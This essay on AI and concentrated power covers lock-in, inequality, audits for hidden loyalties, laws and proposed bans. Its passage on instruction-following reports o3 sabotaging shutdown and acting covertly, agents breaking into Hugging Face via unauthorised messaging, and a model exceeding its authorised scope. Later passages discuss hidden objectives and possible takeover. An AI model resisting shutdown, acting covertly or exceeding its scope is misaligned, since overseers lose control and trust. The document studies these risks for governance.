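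Karnofsky thinks ageing, natural disasters and governments' weak control over their own populations are all more likely to disappear than competition between societies. Competition might still end if one power came to dominate the others, the major powers divided up space, or settlements in space turned out to be easy to defend. He calls his own earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is "far from confident" in the reasoning. He also points out that endless competition could make the future fairly predictable, since it would keep favouring the same kinds of beings.

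### Do AI systems stay within their instructions?

AI systems did not follow instructions reliably enough in 2025 and 2026 to run a permanent institution. In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI systems, gave several models maths problems and told them to let themselves be shut down. OpenAI's o3 still sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs.

Training can reduce such behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research reported that they had trained o3 not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. The share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became better at recognising tests, which may explain part of the improvement. Even at 0.4%, a system that faced one situation like those in the tests each day would act covertly about once every eight months.

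In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. Such communication is a serious problem for majority voting, because copies can spread a mistake that only some of them started with.

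OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI systems obedient, so this failure suggests that obedience is difficult to achieve.

These results are better evidence about the next few years than about what is ultimately feasible. Researchers often design such tests to provoke failures, and developers are racing each other to release more capable models. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a dominant institution would need only human-level AI. It could also use slow, expensive safety methods, because it could stop anyone else from using less reliable systems. But it would first have to become dominant, probably while developers are still racing.

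Unreliable AI would not necessarily leave people able to shape the future either. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if people deploy AGI widely without solving alignment, misaligned AI systems will probably end up ruling the world. Much depends on when people discover the problem. OpenAI found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it, so it could withhold the model. A government that discovered a similar fault after AI systems had taken over its army and power stations might have no way to remove them. The systems' goals might then stay fixed or drift for millions of years, but people would not regain control in either case.

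## Ways to limit concentrated power

A limit on power works only if someone can see the problem, has the authority to act on it, and is still strong enough to enforce a decision. Parliament met all three conditions when it took control of the East India Company, as did the American courts when they broke up Standard Oil. If a government replaced its army with AI systems and only then discovered that they were secretly loyal to someone else, it would know about the problem and have the legal right to act, but it could no longer enforce its decision.

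Enforcement can also come too late. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the judge chose a remedy in September 2025. A company that doubled in size every year would be about 30 times as large by the end of a case that long.

### Does levelling require violence?

History gives little reason to hope that extreme inequality can be reduced peacefully. Scheidel (2017), in *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality*, argues that every large fall in inequality on record followed at least one of four disasters: mass-mobilisation war, radical revolution, state collapse or plague.

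The two world wars reduced inequality because they destroyed factories and houses, governments taxed the rich heavily to pay for the fighting, and inflation wiped out savings. Plagues made workers scarce, so wages rose and rents fell. When a state collapsed, nearly everyone suffered, but the rich had more to lose. Most other wars and most peasant revolts did not reduce inequality. Scheidel thinks the best candidate for peaceful levelling is Latin America in the early 2000s, where the fall in inequality was modest and might not last.

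Critics have proposed other cases in which inequality may have fallen without a catastrophe. Iacono (2018), in *Book Review*, cites research showing that inequality fell in Finland from 1850 to 1900 and in Norway from 1892 to 1914. Finland is a weaker example because a famine killed roughly 8% of its people in the 1860s. Hoyer (2018), in *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account*, adds Portugal, where inequality fell sharply during the Second World War although the country stayed out of it. He also objects that Scheidel mostly tests peaceful reforms one at a time, when a combination might work if governments kept it up for decades.

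Waldenström (2024), in *Wealth and History*, argues that wealth in Western countries became more equal mainly because ordinary households acquired more of it, and he doubts that lasting equalisation needs wars or progressive taxes. Suppose the rich own $80 of every $100 and everyone else owns $20. The rich's share would fall from 80% to 67% if a war destroyed half of their wealth, or if everyone else's wealth doubled. According to his figures, as reported in a review by the Independent Institute, housing and pension funds made up about a quarter of all wealth in 1890 and nearly three-quarters in 2010.

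But most people paid for those houses and pensions out of their wages. Some of the violent levelling depended on labour too. Payne (2019), in *Book Review*, suggests that the four disasters all gave ordinary people more bargaining power. Governments fighting the world wars needed millions of soldiers and factory workers, who could demand votes and welfare in return.

If Payne is right, AI could weaken both the peaceful and the violent routes to equality. A war between machines would give workers no new bargaining power, and a plague wouldn't raise wages if employers could replace the dead with AI systems. Levelling wealth also doesn't necessarily spread power. The Bolsheviks confiscated the fortunes of Russia's rich and then gave a single party control of the country.

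### Safeguards for AI systems

Researchers have proposed several safeguards that would work before a disaster, each aimed at a different way of gaining power. An outside audit, for example, could expose an AI model's hidden loyalties. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model's internal workings, training data and the code its developers used, because a disloyal model might pass every ordinary test.

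An experiment at Anthropic supports this advice. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could study the model's internals and training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only ask the model questions, and it failed. A real plotter would probably also try to remove the evidence from the training data.

Companies could make hidden loyalties in AI models harder to create by giving different teams control of different stages of training. They could also take a digital fingerprint of a finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty that was there from the start. An audit by AI systems would be unreliable if those systems shared the hidden loyalty.

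Training AI systems to put the law above their operator's orders would help against an openly illegal seizure of power. The difficulty is deciding what the law requires in unclear cases, and Forethought finds a danger in each solution it considers:

- If the systems follow what the author of a rule intended, the author may have intentions that nobody else knows about.
- If they obey a court or committee, its members could use them to seize power.
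- If they rely on their own reading of the text, someone may find a loophole.

Developers can reduce these dangers by testing models on a huge number of strange cases. This safeguard would achieve very little in a dictatorship, where the ruler can change the law at will.

Buying AI from several independent suppliers limits the damage one compromised supplier can do. It doesn't protect against a president who openly and lawfully commands all the systems, whoever made them. It also requires several developers with similarly capable models, which might not exist after an intelligence explosion.

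Sharing access to strong models would keep any one group from having sole use of them. Forethought proposes making AI for planning and political strategy widely available. It would give cyber tools first to people who protect important systems, and give AI research tools to a developer's employees and auditors. It would restrict access to AI for weapons design and have several government bodies oversee it. People with access to the same model would still have unequal power, since an executive who runs 10 million copies can do far more than a legislator who can afford to run only 100.

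Sharing access to advanced AI can also be dangerous. Suppose each group with a model that can design a pandemic pathogen has an independent 0.1% chance each year of using it to start a pandemic. The chance of at least one attack is then about 1% a year with ten such groups and about 63% with 1,000.

Limits on officials' use of AI are meant to constrain leaders who already have legal authority. A country could require several people to approve orders to a large force of autonomous weapons, or let each officer command only a few. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, a ban on using such weapons against a country's own citizens, and an off-switch that works without the AI system's cooperation. These rules would slow down a leader who acted alone, but would do much less against one who had appointed everyone whose approval he needed. The off-switch also adds a risk, because whoever held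 it could disarm the country.

Contracts can limit officials too, but Anthropic's restrictions on military use of Claude depended on courts to enforce them. A developer could enforce some terms technically, for example by training a model to refuse certain orders.

80,000 Hours warns that people with enough power may remove safeguards that get in their way. Forethought replies that one person can't remove every safeguard alone, and that some leaders would attempt a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity. Leaders also have a selfish reason to accept limits now, while none of them knows who would win a struggle for power. That reason will weaken once one of them has a clear lead.

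### Sharing ownership and income

Other proposals would spread the profits from AI. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The promise costs investors little today because such profits are unlikely.

Suppose a company promises to give away 20% of any yearly profit above 1% of world output ($1.1 trillion). If it earned $3 trillion, it would owe $380 billion, about $46 for each person in the world. It would keep 87% of its profits and full control of its AI. A company that rich might also be able to break its promise without consequences.

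A public wealth fund could give citizens a share of profits without relying on a company's promise. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision the next year. A public wealth fund's shares could also carry votes in AI companies, but officials would probably cast them, which would give the government more power over the companies.

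In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that private companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. The country where these companies are based would regulate them. Bostrom argues that this would include more people than a secret national project, while relying on company law and stock markets that already exist. Foreign shareholders would also have less reason to sabotage the work.

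The plan's main weakness is that people without savings can't buy shares. Rich households already own most shares, so even a sale open to everyone could leave most of the profits with a few people. Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host country's courts, and that country's government could take over the company.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues that a leading country has a selfish reason to share AI's benefits. If AI produces enormous wealth, a guaranteed 80% of it is better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. The average gain is the same, so this argument should persuade leaders who fear losing everything, but it won't persuade those who are sure of winning or who want to dominate others for its own sake.

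### Laws and agreements in late 2026

Most of the measures aimed at advanced AI in late 2026 dealt mainly with safety, and affected concentrated power only indirectly.

| Measure | Legally binding? | Main concern | Possible effect on concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Dangerous capabilities and AI systems that hack | Outside evaluators could find hidden loyalties if they looked for them |
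| California's SB 53 | Yes | Deaths and large-scale damage | Protects whistleblowers and plans for public computing |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Safety, transparency and copyright | Lets officials outside the United States examine American models |
| FTC inquiry | Not in itself | Safety | Could uncover facts that matter for competition |
| Competition law | Yes | Market power | Can block mergers or break up companies |

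President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document. The companies promised to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the process.

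The accord creates no common auditor or standard way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its message to companies as "police yourselves". Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, controls most of the company's votes, so he could replace directors who displeased him. The signatories acknowledged that their commitments might later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

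State laws can do more because courts can enforce them. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over the AI. A bloodless coup or a monopoly wouldn't meet that definition.

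Illinois's SB 315 and California's newer law on AI auditors could help limit power if auditors working under these laws had to look for hidden loyalties and could examine training data and code. An auditor who checked only whether a company had followed its own safety plan might never look for hidden loyalties.

The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026. It can demand information about general-purpose models, test them, order a company to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models does not include concentrated power among the four risks that developers should always assess, which are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

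EU law also bans AI social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. But it exempts military and national security uses, which matter most for a coup.

In September 2026 an official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. News reports said the inquiry was about safety. The FTC also enforces competition law, so it could use what it learns to challenge a merger or an exclusive deal. Like the accord, the inquiry concerns companies, and neither would stop a president from misusing AI.

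### One developer or many

80,000 Hours gives three reasons why some forms of concentrated power might make AI safer. A sole developer would have no competitors to race, so it could take more time over safety. Fewer groups would be able to use AI to make biological weapons. And if one country held all the power, there would be no wars between great powers. A single project could also spend more on security, which would make its models harder to steal.

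These are serious advantages, especially if strong AI makes weapons cheap. Preventing thousands of groups from building such AI would require someone with the power to find and shut them down.

But centralisation would weaken most of the safeguards against a coup. No rival would have models good enough to check the sole developer's models for hidden loyalties, and the government and army would depend on one supplier. 80,000 Hours also argues that competition to become the sole developer could make people take more risks. Some safeguards avoid the trade-off. For example, an audit that finds hidden goals helps whether a person planted them or they arose by accident.

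If governments centralise AI development, they could still divide control over it. Forethought suggests letting several companies sell access to the central project's models, and having legislators, courts and allied countries oversee the project. Allies would have more influence if they made essential chips or owned large data centres. A coalition would probably act more slowly than one government, but it would be harder for one leader to capture.

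Oversight of AI companies can make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials to do so, as 80,000 Hours notes. An agency that could order changes to a model for safety reasons might later order changes that served the president. Publishing information carries less of this risk than giving officials direct control. Oversight would also be safer if it included legislators from all major parties, courts and independent auditors, so that the head of government could not direct all of it.

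### Stopping until AI can be governed

Others think that AI development should stop until people can govern its use. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. Tens of thousands of people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed the statement within days.

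A ban on advanced AI would address both misalignment and human misuse. It would also give legislators time to write rules before anyone had a decisive lead. Requiring public approval also matters for limiting power, because AI that reliably obeyed one ruler could be safe in a narrow technical sense even though most people would reject it.

A ban on superintelligence would get harder to enforce if algorithms kept improving. If they continued to become about 2.5 times more efficient each year, as they have recently, a model that needs 10,000 chips to train today would need only about 100 in five years. A lasting ban would have to cover research or increasingly small computing projects, and the inspectors would need considerable power of their own. The ban might also come too late if less capable AI were enough for a coup.

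Forethought considers ways to slow AI progress. The United States and China could limit how many power stations or chips each builds in a year, which would be easier to check than a limit on software. Suppose keeping to the limit is worth 3 points a year to each country while both cooperate. A country that cheats gets 5 points in the first year, but then its rival stops cooperating and it gets 1 point a year. After three years, it has 7 points, but would have had 9 if both had kept cooperating.

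That reasoning fails if one year of cheating would give a country a permanent lead, because its rival could no longer punish it. The two countries would therefore need to reach an agreement before an intelligence explosion began, and be able to detect cheating within weeks or months.

### Safeguards that are meant to last

Some limits on power are themselves mild forms of lock-in. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amendments that would abolish its protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. The drafters meant to make such changes less likely, though Germans could still adopt a new constitution. Most people would welcome this kind of limit because it protects their ability to change other things.

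Permanent rules are riskier when nobody yet knows what the right rule is. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years, because mortality tables showed that about half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within that time. Forethought also proposes expiry dates for new institutions, including any international project to build AGI. The countries that created Intelsat, a satellite organisation, began with an interim agreement in 1964 and replaced it with a permanent one nine years later. The interim agreement made it easier for countries other than the United States to join.

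Expiry dates can also destroy safeguards. If a right had to be renewed every 19 years and each renewal vote had a 95% chance of passing, the right would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten votes. Expiry dates suit emergency powers and control over a central AI project better than they suit the right to vote, because the people who hold those powers would have to persuade others to extend them.
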